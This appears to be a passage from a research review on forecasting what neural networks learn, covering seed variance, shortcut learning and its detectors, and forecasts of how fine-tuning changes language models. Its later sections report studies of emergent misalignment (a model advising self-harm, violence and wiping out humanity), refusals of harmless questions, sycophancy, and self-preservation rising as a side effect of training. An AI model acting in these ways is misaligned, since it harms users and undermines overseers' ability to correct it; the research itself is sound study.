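Lovering and colleagues compared feature pairs within one pretrained model. *Learning Which Features Matter* (Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) instead varied the amount of pretraining. It used RoBERTa models pretrained on 1 million to 1 billion words, with three models for each amount, plus the public RoBERTa-base model, which was pretrained on about 30 billion words.

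They fine-tuned these models on 20 ambiguous tasks, each pairing a grammatical rule with a surface rule. In one task, every positive example had a main verb ending in "-ing" and contained the word "the". The researchers then tested the models on sentences where the two rules gave opposite answers. They repeated the experiment after replacing 0.1%, 0.3% or 1% of the training examples with ones that contradicted the surface rule.

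| Words of pretraining | Contradicting examples needed before the grammatical rule began to win |
|---|---|
| 1 million | Change still incomplete at 1% |
| 10 million | Between 0.3% and 1% |
| 100 million | Between 0.3% and 1% |
| 1 billion | Between 0.1% and 0.3% |
| About 30 billion | Change already under way at 0% |

In control tasks with only one rule, the models pretrained on 1 million or 10 million words learned two of the four grammatical features but did poorly on the other two. The models with more pretraining learned all four. RoBERTa therefore needed far less pretraining to represent grammatical features than to prefer them. A forecaster who checked only whether a model could represent a grammatical feature would have predicted far too often that the feature would win.

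The last row of the table comes from a single model, which was also pretrained on a wider range of text, so the amount of pretraining may not explain the whole change. That model still often followed the surface rule when no training examples contradicted it. The result also depended on the pair of rules. Without any contradicting examples, most of the models learned the grammatical rule over one based on sentence length, but they were strongly biased toward a rule based on capital letters over the grammatical one.

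Further training after pretraining can also change the winner. *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations* (2023) put ambiguous examples in the prompts of two versions of GPT-3. On sentence pairs, the base version tended to rely on surface features such as word overlap, while the version trained to follow instructions tended to rely on meaning.

Even a network's weights before pretraining can affect how well it performs after fine-tuning. In *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning* (2026), small transformers pretrained on modular arithmetic generally had lower error after fine-tuning if the weights representing the input symbols started small.

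### One hundred runs of the same fine-tuning

So far, we have assumed that the model and the data determine the outcome. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) tested that assumption in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* by fine-tuning BERT on MNLI 100 times. All the runs started from the same pretrained BERT and differed only in the order of the examples and the starting weights of the small classifier on top.

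The 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on ordinary MNLI examples. McCoy and colleagues then tested them on HANS, a set of sentence pairs designed to expose three shortcuts. A model that uses the *lexical overlap* shortcut predicts that a sentence implies any other sentence built from its words. One that uses the *subsequence* shortcut predicts that a sentence implies any unbroken run of words within it, and one that uses the *constituent* shortcut predicts that a sentence implies any complete grammatical unit within it. The targeted shortcut gives the wrong answer on half of the HANS examples.

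On the examples where lexical overlap gives the wrong answer, accuracy ranged from 5% to 55% across runs, where guessing would give 50%. The spread was wider for some constructions. When the second sentence swapped the subject and object of the first, accuracy ranged from 0% to 66%, with an average of 19%.

The runs did agree on some sentences. When the first sentence was passive, as in "The senators were helped by the managers", and the second reversed the roles, no run scored above 4%. A forecaster could have confidently predicted failure on these sentences for any seed, but could have given only a probability for the sentences with swapped subjects and objects.

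*Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes later work by Juneja and colleagues suggesting that the models that succeeded on the overlap examples and those that failed had found separate solutions. The two groups lay in different *basins*, regions of low loss with higher loss between them.

Ordinary test scores can vary more between seeds than they did on MNLI. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning* (2025) reports that accuracy on a small test of causal reasoning had a standard deviation of about 3.6 percentage points over five seeds.

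### Chance during pretraining

McCoy and colleagues suspected that the spread would be larger if the pretraining seed varied too. D'Amour and colleagues pretrained BERT-large five times, fine-tuned each copy 20 times, and found that both seeds affected which shortcuts the models used. In one task, the models had to work out whom a pronoun referred to and could use stereotypes about occupations as a shortcut. The correlation between a model's gender associations and the real share of women in each occupation ranged from 0.26 to 0.51, while ordinary accuracy stayed between 96.0% and 96.5%. Models from the same pretraining run tended to have similar correlations.

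Ordinary accuracy did not help to identify the better models. Across the 100 models fine-tuned on MNLI, its rank correlation with HANS accuracy was only 0.07.

*Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* (Yang and Park, 2026) studied the pretraining seed on a larger scale, with 278 small transformers. Yang and Park pretrained the models on statements about distances and other geometric relations among 5,175 cities, identified only by code names. They then fine-tuned each model to calculate angles between lines joining cities. Each fine-tuning question used cities only from the Americas or only from elsewhere, but the test questions mixed the two groups.

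The models' final pretraining losses lay within 5% of one another, but their test accuracy ranged from 0.07 to 0.50. The pretraining seed affected accuracy much more than the fine-tuning seed did, except in models near the boundary between success and failure. Only 15 of the 278 models scored above 0.30, and only two of those were among the 27 with the lowest pretraining loss. A linear probe applied before fine-tuning was a better predictor. Its top tenth included seven of the 15 but missed the other eight. A model picked at random from that tenth would have about a one in four chance of scoring above 0.30, compared with one in 18 for a model picked from the full set.

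Yang and Park also changed the internal representations directly. Supplying the true coordinates of every city raised average test accuracy from 0.17 to 0.90, while supplying shuffled coordinates left it at 0.17. Training two poor models to match a good model's internal activity raised their accuracy after fine-tuning to about 0.28, but training them to match its outputs did not help. Two models can therefore give almost the same answers before fine-tuning and still learn different things from it, so a forecaster may need to examine their internal activity. Yang and Park have not found a property of that activity that reliably predicts the result.

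### When runs agree

If the best possible predictor has to use a shortcut, as with the surgeons' ink marks, every well-trained model should learn it, whatever its seed. Models trained from different seeds are more likely to learn different rules when several rules fit the data equally well and the training process doesn't strongly favour any of them.

Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024), in *Sometimes I am a Tree*, show how the data can create either situation. They trained small language models to turn statements into questions. The models could learn to move the first auxiliary verb to the front, or to move the main auxiliary verb, as English grammar requires. The two rules produce the same question from "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait", but different questions from "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move". All the questions in the training data fitted both rules.

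The models were also trained to copy statements, and the structure of these statements determined which rule they learned. Sentences with a clause in the middle, like the second unicorn example, favour the grammatical rule because a model has to keep track of which verb belongs to which subject. Without such sentences, none of the 50 seeds produced a model that learned the grammatical rule. When all the copied statements had this form, the models strongly favoured the grammatical rule.

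Models trained on a mixture of the two kinds of example behaved differently from run to run. When a tenth of the examples were of the simpler kind, runs that settled on a rule ended near either 0% or 100% accuracy on sentences that separate the rules, while other runs kept switching between the rules during training. Yet all the models performed equally well on ordinary examples. When sentence structures varied little, the models memorised particular patterns, and when the variety was intermediate, their results depended on the seed.

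A forecaster could measure both properties of the data before training, but would still need pilot runs to find the range where the seeds disagree, since Qin and colleagues found it by experiment.

Different seeds can also produce changes in the same direction but of different sizes. *Do Language Models Know What Not to Say?* (2026) fine-tuned GPT-2 on data meant to strengthen or weaken its preference for a grammatical construction, and the preference moved in the predicted direction each time with all five seeds. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), fine-tuning always made models more harmful, but one small Llama model could score 0.73 or 0.82 for harmfulness depending on the seed.

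### Whether scale narrows the spread

If larger models gave more consistent results, seeds would matter less for the models developers care about most. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) found some support for this in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*. They replaced the last attention layer and output layer of a pretrained Qwen2.5 model with random weights, then trained it on news text mixed with multiple-choice questions. They did this 80 times for each mixture.

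When questions made up 10% of the data, copies of the 0.5-billion-parameter model trained with different seeds split into two groups. Some scored near zero because they had not relearned the answer format, and the rest scored at least 25%, the score for guessing. All copies of the 1.5-billion-parameter model scored around 25% or higher, but they split in the same way when the data contained fewer questions. The larger model's results therefore still depended on the seed, but at a lower proportion of questions.

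Other comparisons give different results. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) fine-tuned BERT-base and BERT-large 1,000 times each to recognise paraphrases. The standard deviation of the test error was 0.80 percentage points for BERT-base and 2.24 for BERT-large.

D'Amour and colleagues compared a standard image network with a larger one pretrained on far more images. The larger network had a smaller spread in accuracy between runs on pixelated photographs (0.8 percentage points, compared with 2.4) but a larger spread on photographs with altered contrast (1.9, compared with 0.8). Its runs all shared the same pretraining, so these figures may understate its spread.

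Evidence from more recent models is sparse because, as *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) notes, fine-tuning a large model with several seeds is expensive. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) used three seeds to fine-tune a 35-billion-parameter model to reason in Greek. Changing the seed affected accuracy more than any change to the data or training recipe in the study. The share of answers without the required final line ranged from 3% to 41% across the seeds, yet all three models always reasoned in Greek. A forecaster therefore can't tell from a model's size alone whether the seed will matter, and it can matter for one behaviour of a model but not another.

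### Forecasting a probability

When runs with different seeds learn different solutions, the right forecast is a probability for each solution. If 60% of runs learn a shortcut, a forecaster who gives it a probability of 0.6 will have an average Brier score of 0.24 (lower is better), while one who says it is certain will score 0.40. Nobody can do better than 0.24 on average without information about the particular run, so even a perfect forecast can have a score that looks poor.

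Pilot runs can estimate this probability, but a few are not enough. If the true rate is 60%, the estimate has a standard error of about 15 percentage points with ten runs and about 5 with 100. Agreement among three runs is weak evidence that other seeds would give the same result. If 80% of runs learn the shortcut, three runs will all agree just over half the time.

A developer usually fine-tunes one particular pretrained model, so the useful probability is that model's chance of learning the shortcut. D'Amour and colleagues argue that stress-test results describe individual pretrained models, not whole architectures. For example, suppose that half of all pretraining runs produce models that learn the shortcut in 90% of fine-tuning runs, and the other half produce models that learn it in 10%. Someone who doesn't know which kind they have can do no better than predict 0.5, for a Brier score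 of 0.25. Someone who does know can predict 0.9 or 0.1 and will score 0.09 on average.

Averaging over seeds can also hide which rules the models learned. Biderman and colleagues point out that averaging treats the differences between runs as noise. In Qin and colleagues' mixed data, an average accuracy of 50% could come from two groups of models that had each learned a different rule perfectly. A forecast for such data should give the share of runs expected to learn each rule and the share expected not to settle on one. For runs that don't settle, it also has to specify the training step, because the same run can follow different rules at different times.

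## Shortcuts found in real datasets, and attempts to spot them early

Nobody designed the shortcuts in ordinary photographs and medical scans, so predicting them is harder than predicting which of several planted features a network will use. The best-known examples include image texture, backgrounds and hospital marks in X-rays, and researchers came to suspect each in a different way.

### Texture in photographs

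Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, found that convolutional networks can rely more on an object's texture than on its shape. The common view had been that these networks combine edges into parts and parts into whole shapes. The researchers made 1,280 pictures from 16 categories, each giving one object the surface of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape 95.9% of the time, while a ResNet-50 chose it 22.1% of the time.

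The usual expectation was therefore wrong, at least on this test. Earlier hints had come from networks that researchers had already trained. These networks could still classify pictures whose overall shape had gone, and they did badly on line sketches. Another hint came from a network that could only use patches of 9 by 9 pixels. Its five best guesses included the right label for 70.0% of ImageNet pictures. This shows that local detail predicts the label well, but not that an unrestricted network will rely on it.

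The training data strongly affected whether networks relied on texture or shape. When the researchers replaced the texture of every training picture with that of a random painting, the patch network's score fell to 10.0%. A ResNet-50 trained on these pictures chose the shape 81% of the time.

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, dispute the original finding. They point out that the texture in the mixed pictures covers the background as well as the object, and also carries colour and fragments of shape. People also answered by clicking on outline icons, which may have made them favour shape. Burgert and colleagues instead removed one kind of information at a time from ordinary pictures. A ResNet-50 kept 80% of its accuracy when they smoothed away texture, 83% when they cut each picture into nine pieces and shuffled them, and only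 28% when they shuffled 36 pieces. They concluded that such networks rely mainly on local shape. A ResNet-50 with a more modern training recipe kept 62% with 36 pieces.

Shuffling 36 pieces may simply destroy more information than smoothing does. Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, tried to correct for this by measuring the damage as

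1 − J(altered) / J(clean),

where J is the spread between categories divided by the spread within them, calculated from fixed image statistics. When they compared alterations that did similar damage, all five convolutional networks they tested lost more accuracy from blurring than from warping, which again suggests greater reliance on texture. This doesn't settle the dispute, because blurring also removes some shape information and warping is a different alteration from shuffling.

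*On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (Kim and colleagues, 2026) shows that some of the mixed pictures in the original test do not separate the two cues cleanly. The usual score also leaves out every answer that matches neither cue. A network that gives 20 shape answers and 60 texture answers out of 100 therefore gets the same score, 25%, as one that gives only 2 shape answers and 6 texture answers.

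Mixed pictures show which cue a network follows when two cues conflict, while removing information shows how much its accuracy on ordinary pictures depends on each cue. A forecast that a network "will use texture" therefore can't be scored unless it specifies which test will be used.

### Backgrounds

Studies going back to 2007 had found that image classifiers could use backgrounds, so this shortcut was an obvious candidate, but it was unclear how much modern networks relied on it. In *Noise or Signal*, Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) cut objects out of ImageNet pictures from nine broad classes and pasted them onto other backgrounds.

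Networks trained only on backgrounds classified 40–50% of new pictures correctly, compared with 11% for guessing. To measure how much networks relied on backgrounds, the researchers compared accuracy on objects pasted onto backgrounds from their own class and onto random backgrounds. Accuracy was 13 to 22 percentage points lower on random backgrounds for networks trained on the nine classes, and 6 to 14 points lower for networks trained on all of ImageNet.

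Xiao and colleagues tested whether ImageNet training reduced reliance on backgrounds because of its finer classes or its larger number of pictures, and found no evidence for either explanation. More accurate networks tended to be better at classifying backgrounds alone, yet they lost less accuracy when the background was misleading. A forecaster who knew how predictive backgrounds were could have identified the shortcut, but would have had little basis for predicting how strongly each network would rely on it.

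### Hospital marks and chest drains

Researchers discovered the hospital shortcut in pneumonia detectors after the detectors did badly on X-rays from other hospitals. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained a network on X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the US National Institutes of Health. Its AUROC was 0.931 on new X-rays from those two sources but 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana.

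About 34% of the Mount Sinai X-rays had a pneumonia label, compared with 1.2% of those from the NIH. Predicting pneumonia from the hospital alone gives an AUROC of 0.861. A separate network correctly identified an X-ray's source more than 99.9% of the time. Anyone with the data could have made both measurements before training the pneumonia detector, and together they would have been a strong warning of this shortcut.

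Zech and colleagues tested this explanation by varying how the pneumonia cases were divided between the two sources while keeping the overall rate at 5%. When both sources had the same rate, the AUROC was 0.739 on new X-rays from those sources and 0.732 on X-rays from Indiana. When the rate was 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH, the AUROCs were 0.899 and 0.641. Making the hospital more predictive of pneumonia therefore improved the detector's performance on X-rays from the original sources but worsened it on those from Indiana.

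The metal token was only one of many clues to the hospital. The researchers divided NIH X-rays into 49 regions, and on average about 36 of them were each enough to identify the source with at least 95% confidence. Predicting the token and covering it up would have left most of the shortcut in place. At Mount Sinai, emergency-department scanners stored their images with the colours inverted, and the researchers noticed this only when they inspected the images by hand.

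Of these cases, chest drains come closest to a successful forecast. Doctors treat a pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, by inserting a tube, so many X-rays labelled "pneumothorax" show one. Zech and colleagues repeated an earlier warning that a network might learn to detect the tube instead of the condition. *Shortcut Learning Through the Lens of Early Training Dynamics* (Murali, Yu and colleagues, 2023) later reported that a network trained on the NIH data had an AUROC of 0.94 when the patients with the condition had drains and 0.74 when they did not. Patients with drains may differ in other ways, so the gap doesn't isolate the effect of the tube. The warning was based on knowledge of medical practice rather than a theory of training, and it included no probability that could be scored.

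### Why shortcut benchmarks say little about prediction

Once researchers know about a shortcut, they can build a benchmark around it by labelling every picture with both its class and the shortcut feature. Waterbirds consists of cut-out birds pasted onto photographs of land or water, usually with landbirds on land and waterbirds on water. The two kinds of bird and two kinds of background form four groups, and researchers usually report accuracy on the worst group, which will be low if a network relies on the background. CelebA consists of ordinary portraits, from which researchers choose two annotated attributes that tend to occur together, such as blond hair and gender.

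These benchmarks are useful for testing whether a new training method reduces reliance on a known shortcut. They are much less useful for testing predictions of which shortcut a network will learn, because their makers chose a feature they expected networks to use. Researchers sometimes strengthen that feature further. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, for example, shrank the birds so that the shortcut would affect the network more.

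A forecaster with no method would nearly always be right by naming the feature chosen for each benchmark. An AUROC could not be calculated if the network learned the shortcut in every case. A fair test would also need to include many plausible features that networks ignored.

### A network too weak for the intended rule

The detectors that take the least compute need only the labelled data and a small training run. Dagaev, Roads and colleagues (2021), in *A Too-Good-to-be-True Prior to Reduce Shortcut Reliance*, reason that a very simple network should fail at a hard task. If it does almost as well as a large network, the data may contain a shortcut.

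The first test compared a linear classifier with a 56-layer ResNet on handwritten digits whose colour indicated the label. The linear classifier came within 2.9 percentage points of the ResNet, whose accuracy fell from 99.9% on coloured digits to 38.4% on ordinary ones. The second test used small photographs with an added texture shortcut. The simple network scored 70.1% and the large one 88.0% with the shortcut, but they scored 8.5% and 41.4% on the original photographs.

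One could train the simple network first and use its score as a forecast. Dagaev and colleagues instead compared that score with a trained large network's, and they did not set a threshold for raising an alarm. A suitable threshold would be difficult to find. On ordinary handwritten digits, a linear classifier scores about 92% and a good convolutional network over 99%, a gap of roughly 7 points. The gap in the texture test was 17.9 points, so any threshold high enough to catch the texture shortcut would also flag ordinary digits.

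The same idea can pick out individual images. Dagaev and colleagues took pairs of classes from CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, and added either a short coloured line or faint noise to 30% of the images. They gave each image the weight

w = 1 − p(correct label),

using the probability from a network with a single convolutional layer. Images that the simple network found easy got low weights. From these weights, a classifier could tell whether an image contained the coloured line 91.5% of the time. Weights from a large network gave 70.0%, which is what one would get by always answering "no shortcut".

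In these experiments, where all the shortcuts were planted, training the large network with the simple network's weights made it more accurate on images with misleading shortcuts and slightly less accurate on ordinary ones. The method identifies suspiciously easy images, but someone still has to work out what they have in common. It would also miss a shortcut too complex for the simple network to learn, and flag a core feature that happened to be easy.

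### Frequencies that set one class apart

Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues (2023), in *What do neural networks learn in image classification?*, proposed a measure that requires no training at all. They split each picture into waves of different frequencies and averaged the strength of each wave over each class. For class i and frequency (u, v), the measure is

Σ sign(Eᵢ(u, v) − Eⱼ(u, v)),

where E is the average strength and the sum runs over all other classes j. With ten classes, it runs from −9, when class i has the weakest signal at that frequency, to +9, when it has the strongest.

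In a ten-class subset of ImageNet, zebra images were unusually strong at middle and high frequencies, and hummingbird images were unusually weak at almost all frequencies. A ResNet-18 generally learned these two classes faster than the others during the first 1,200 training steps. The measure can therefore help forecast what a network learns early, though the researchers picked out the two classes by looking at the results rather than by applying a fixed rule.

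A network can learn a class early without relying on a shortcut for it. To find shortcuts, Wang and colleagues used a second method, which requires a trained network. They removed one frequency at a time, recorded how much the loss rose, and kept the 5% of frequencies that mattered most for each class. They then filtered all the test pictures to leave only those frequencies. If the network still recognised the class but also put many other pictures into it, they counted those frequencies as a shortcut.

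For the ResNet-18, this method identified shortcuts for zebras and container ships. The network still classified 80% of the filtered zebras correctly, and it labelled 11.8% of the other filtered pictures as zebras. If we treat the first measure as a forecast of shortcuts, which Wang and colleagues did not, it correctly predicted the zebra shortcut, wrongly predicted one for hummingbirds and missed the one for container ships. A ResNet-50 trained on the same data had shortcuts for container ships and airliners, so the data alone could not determine the full list of classes with shortcuts.

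Spectral bias is also limited as a forecast because, in classification, how distinctive a frequency is can matter more than how low it is. In each of their artificial datasets, a single class contained only frequencies from one band. Networks learned that class first wherever the band lay, even at the highest frequencies.

Testing frequencies one at a time is slow. *Do ImageNet-trained models learn shortcuts?* (2025) makes the search practical for datasets with many classes by sampling patches of the spectrum and narrowing them down in stages. The search examines a trained network, so it detects shortcuts after the network has learned them rather than predicting them.

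### Signals from the first part of training

Other methods monitor the network during training. Murali and colleagues use *prediction depth*, which measures how many layers a network needs to classify an input. At each layer, they find the training examples that produce the activations most similar to the input's, and use those examples' labels to predict the input's label. The prediction depth is the first layer after which this prediction stays the same. A low value means the input is easy for that network.

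They first tested this on pairs of images joined together, with one half as the core feature and the other as the potential shortcut. They measured the average depth for each kind of image separately. In the three cases where the potential shortcut had the greater depth, a ResNet-18 scored over 98% even after they blanked out the shortcut. In the three cases where the potential shortcut had the lower depth, accuracy fell to about 50%, 50% and 69%. When the features are known and can be separated, depth measured in pilot runs could be used to predict whether a network will rely on the potential shortcut.

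The method gives early warning of shortcuts that nobody has listed. When Murali and colleagues trained a network to detect pneumothorax (a collapsed lung), many X-rays already had a low depth after one pass through the training data. This was suspicious because the condition is hard even for radiologists to detect. Heat maps of the early layers highlighted chest drains and other irrelevant marks. In all their experiments with shortcuts, low depths appeared within two passes.

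The warning depends on someone judging how hard the task should be, since easy tasks can also have a low depth. Handwritten digits without any added shortcut had an average depth of only 2.2. Murali and colleagues also already knew about the chest drains, and a known shortcut is easier to recognise in a heat map than an unfamiliar one.

*Monitoring Shortcut Learning using Mutual Information* (Adnan, Ioannou and colleagues, 2022) tracks how much information a network's internal representation keeps about its input. This quantity should fall as the network learns a simple shortcut, because the network can then discard almost everything else. Adnan and colleagues trained a network to separate odd from even digits after adding a small white patch to every even one. The information rose at first and then dropped sharply, and the loss on digits without the patch began to rise at about the same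 time.

The signal was weaker when only some of the even digits had a patch, a setup closer to most natural shortcuts. In portraits where all the men had black hair and all the women had blond hair, the information settled at a lower level than in data without the shortcut, but developers usually don't have a shortcut-free version of their data for comparison. The calculation also applies only to infinitely wide networks.

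### Searching for shortcuts that nobody listed

Several newer methods search for candidate shortcuts automatically, but most start from a trained network. *ShortcutProbe* (2025) looks for directions in the network's internal activity that images from different classes share and that lead to wrong predictions. The user must choose how many directions to allow, since too few can miss a shortcut and too many can pick up irrelevant information. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (2026) maps which parts of each image contribute to a suspected shortcut and groups similar maps together. On datasets that include Waterbirds and chest X-rays, some small groups contained a large share of the test errors.

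*Peel, Don't Whack* (2026) comes closer to naming shortcuts in words. It collects images that a trained classifier has trouble with and compares the concepts they contain. On Waterbirds, a model that matches images with text produced the candidates "sea", "harbor" and "forest", and the method found the background shortcut with every random seed. It did less well on two datasets with more than one shortcut each. A strict scoring rule counted only the background as found, while a more lenient rule counted all the shortcuts.

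The method's results depend heavily on its design. A language model that summarised image captions suggested irrelevant features such as pirate-themed settings. It never suggested gender as a shortcut in CelebA because its instructions excluded the identity of the main object. On another dataset, the validation images came from the same source as the training images, so the classifier made at most five errors per class on them. This left the method with almost no errors to examine, even though the classifier could still fail on new backgrounds.

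### Hindsight and false alarms

Real datasets contain shortcuts that an experimenter might never think to plant, such as inverted colours in images from one department's scanners. These shortcuts are often harder to isolate than planted ones.

The real cases are a biased sample because researchers usually choose ones where a network failed. Knowing about the chest drains makes an early peak in a graph look like a clear warning. To judge how useful that warning is, we would also need to know how often similar peaks appear in networks that turn out to be sound.

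Few studies count such false alarms, but *Gradient-based Model Shortcut Detection for Time Series Classification* (2025) tested its detector on datasets with and without a planted shortcut. The detector flagged 79.2% of the altered datasets and none of the unaltered ones. However, it needs a trained network, and the researchers had to assume that the unaltered datasets contained no natural shortcuts.

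Ravuru and Srivastava show that searching for correlations alone could raise many false alarms. In their sentiment data, the causal check showed that the model relied on none of the candidate patterns.

False alarms matter more when real shortcuts are rare. Suppose a network will rely on five of a dataset's 100 candidate features, and a detector catches 80% of the real shortcuts but wrongly flags 10% of the other features. On average, it will flag four real shortcuts and 9.5 harmless features, so fewer than a third of its warnings will be correct.

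## Forecasting how fine-tuning will change a language model

Suppose a developer fine-tunes a language model on programming answers that contain security flaws. These examples fit both the rule "write insecure code" and the broader rule "behave badly in general". Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o only on insecure code and showed in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025) that a model can learn the broader rule. In some of its answers to prompts unrelated to programming, the fine-tuned model told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make quick money, and argued for wiping out humanity (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, 2026).

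Training a language model on a narrow set of flawed examples can cause broad bad behaviour, which researchers call *emergent misalignment*. It is one of several unexpected results. Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026) write in *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* that the research community has "repeatedly been surprised" by how models generalise. A few groups have now tried to make forecasts that they can score.

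### Why the broad rule might win

The training loss can't explain why the model learns the broad rule, since the narrow rule also fits the data. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding by Soligo and colleagues (2026) that the broad rule is much easier to reach than the narrow one, by measures of efficiency and stability. Efficiency could matter here much as it does in the theory of grokking, where training shifts towards whichever mechanism gives the same outputs with smaller parameters.

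Zhang and colleagues looked for a narrow solution by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-32B on risky financial advice with several learning-rate schedules. They then searched for pairs of runs in which one run had both lower training loss and better behaviour on unrelated questions than the other. The largest difference in behaviour within these pairs shrank as they added test questions, which suggests that the differences were mostly sampling noise. They tested only a mild intervention on one model and one dataset, so the result doesn't show that a narrow solution can't be found.

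In most of their other experiments, misalignment rose as training loss fell. So a forecast of emergent misalignment has to specify how long training will last, as did the forecast for the simple two-feature model.

### Details that change the effect

Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, found that an incidental property of the data can easily mislead researchers. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. The model became misaligned in the first phase, recovered after only about 40 safe examples, and stayed well behaved through the second round of risky advice. This apparently lasting resistance depended on the safe answers being much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers made the lengths similar, the second round of risky advice misaligned the model again.

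Zhang and colleagues built two datasets from chemistry questions on a public forum, one with the most upvoted answers and one with the most downvoted. Fine-tuning on either dataset caused broad misalignment, though the downvoted answers caused more. A forecaster who looked only for bad advice would have missed the risk from the upvoted answers.

The model matters as well. Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned eight open models on each of 13 datasets and measured eight kinds of misaligned behaviour. If r is the rate of a behaviour before fine-tuning and r′ the rate afterwards, their measure is

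Δ = (r′ − r) / (1 − r),

the share of the possible increase that actually occurred. A rise from 0.2 to 0.6, for example, gives 0.5. Averaged over behaviours and datasets, Δ ranged from 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B to 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B, with no clear relationship to size. Some of this range may have other causes. Ministral also lost 6.7 percentage points on tests of capability, so some of its bad answers may reflect incompetence. For Qwen3.8-27B, the fine-tuning method left a large part of the network's unusual architecture unchanged, which may have limited the effect.

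### Forecasting named faults from a dataset

Chen and colleagues' benchmark tests whether anyone can predict such changes before training. They fine-tuned 17 models on a selection of 32 datasets. Ten of these datasets contain 1,000 answers each, with one fault in one subject, such as finance answers that give exact forecasts with no mention of uncertainty, or refusals of harmless history questions. Chen and colleagues kept only answers that a GPT-5 monitor did not flag as unsafe, so the faults are fairly subtle. Six more datasets contain accurate answers, and the other 16 come from real training data, mostly with faulty examples mixed in.

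For each of the 16 faults they wrote 200 multiple-choice questions with one misaligned option, and sampled each model's answer 20 times per question. The rise in the misaligned option had to be larger than

τ = μ + Kσ,

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the change in the same model after fine-tuning on the six accurate datasets. They chose K for each model so that harmless data would cross the threshold at most about 5% of the time. If harmless data raised the rate by 1 percentage point on average, with a standard deviation of 0.5, and K were 2, a rise would have to exceed 2 points.

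The test set paired the five most capable models with nine datasets, all held out of the forecaster's training. The fault appeared in 95 of the 426 resulting cases.

Chen and colleagues first asked 17 frontier models for the probability of a rise in each case, showing them 100 of the training examples, the target model's current behaviour and the rule for counting a rise. The AUROCs ran from 0.48 to 0.65, where guessing gives 0.5, and Claude Opus 4.6 did best. When the target models forecast their own changes, the AUROC was 0.448. This result is weak evidence about self-knowledge, because the target models were weaker than the other forecasters and might have been bad at forecasting any model.

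A simple statistical model did much better. It uses four numbers:

- α, how often the fault appeared in earlier fine-tuning runs on other models and datasets;
- γ, a rating of how consistently the dataset would push a model towards this fault;
- B, the highest such rating for the dataset across all 16 faults;
- b, how often the target model already chose the misaligned option.

The ratings come from language models. A GPT-5 agent searches the dataset and writes a short report on its harmful patterns, and Gemini 2.5 Pro then scores the report and a sample of examples for each fault. With each number expressed in standard deviations from its average, the fitted formula is

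log-odds = −1.97 + 0.96α − 0.50γ + 2.40B − 0.19b.

An average case gets a probability of about 12%. If both ratings of the dataset are one standard deviation above average, the probability rises to about 48%. The negative weight on γ is hard to interpret because γ and B are nearly the same number (their correlation is 0.97), and dropping γ made no real difference to the forecasts. B is the important rating, and it does not depend on which fault is being forecast. A dataset that strongly encourages one fault tends to cause several, as one would expect if models learn a broad rule.

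### How good a score of 0.801 is

This forecaster reached an AUROC of 0.801 and a Brier score of 0.134. Always predicting the overall base rate of 22% would give a Brier score of about 0.17, so the forecaster lowers the error by a little under a quarter. Predicting each fault's own base rate is a tougher baseline, with a Brier score of 0.153 and an AUROC of 0.713, which is already better than any frontier model scored when asked directly.

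The base rate of a fault can't help a developer choose between datasets, however, because it is the same for all of them. When Chen and colleagues compared cases with the same fault, reading the data raised the AUROC from exactly 0.5 for the base rate to about 0.79 for the full forecaster. When they compared cases with the same dataset, the AUROC was about 0.84 with or without the ratings from reading the data.

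The forecaster is best used to rate how hazardous a dataset is, because it predicts little about differences between models. Only b depends on the target model, and its contribution was too small to distinguish reliably from chance. Two models with similar starting behaviour get almost the same forecast for a dataset, even if one is as resistant as Qwen3.8-27B appeared to be and the other as susceptible as Ministral.

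The result was fairly stable when the researchers held out different models and datasets for testing. Over 200 random splits, the AUROC ranged from 0.71 to 0.90, with a median of 0.82. A developer with one new dataset should expect an AUROC within that range, but can't know where in the range it will fall.

Chen and colleagues also gave the four numbers to GPT-5.6 Sol and let it combine them. Its AUROC was almost as good, at 0.785, but its Brier score was 0.206, which is worse than always answering 22%. It ranked the cases in roughly the right order, but its probabilities didn't match how often faults appear.

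### Forecasting the side effects of training a trait

A developer may also want to know what else will change when fine-tuning works as intended. Hunter and colleagues studied 24 traits, including cooperation, sycophancy and power-seeking. They fine-tuned three models on 50 example answers for one trait at a time, then measured how much each of the other traits changed, which they call *spillover*. A language model scored the models' answers from 0 to 100, and the researchers rescaled the scores to properly count changes near either end.

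Some of the spillover was unwelcome. In all three models, training the model to be more cooperative made it more willing to help with harmful requests, and training it to claim sentience increased its tendency towards self-preservation. On average, other traits changed about a quarter as much as the targeted trait.

They then compared several ways of predicting the spillover from fine-tuning.

| Basis of the prediction | Rank correlation with measured spillover |
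|---|---|
| The same fine-tuning on the other two models | 0.71 |
| A system prompt asking the same model for the trait | 0.58 |
| The average effect of fine-tuning the same model on other traits | 0.58 |
| Reinforcement learning towards the same trait | 0.42 |
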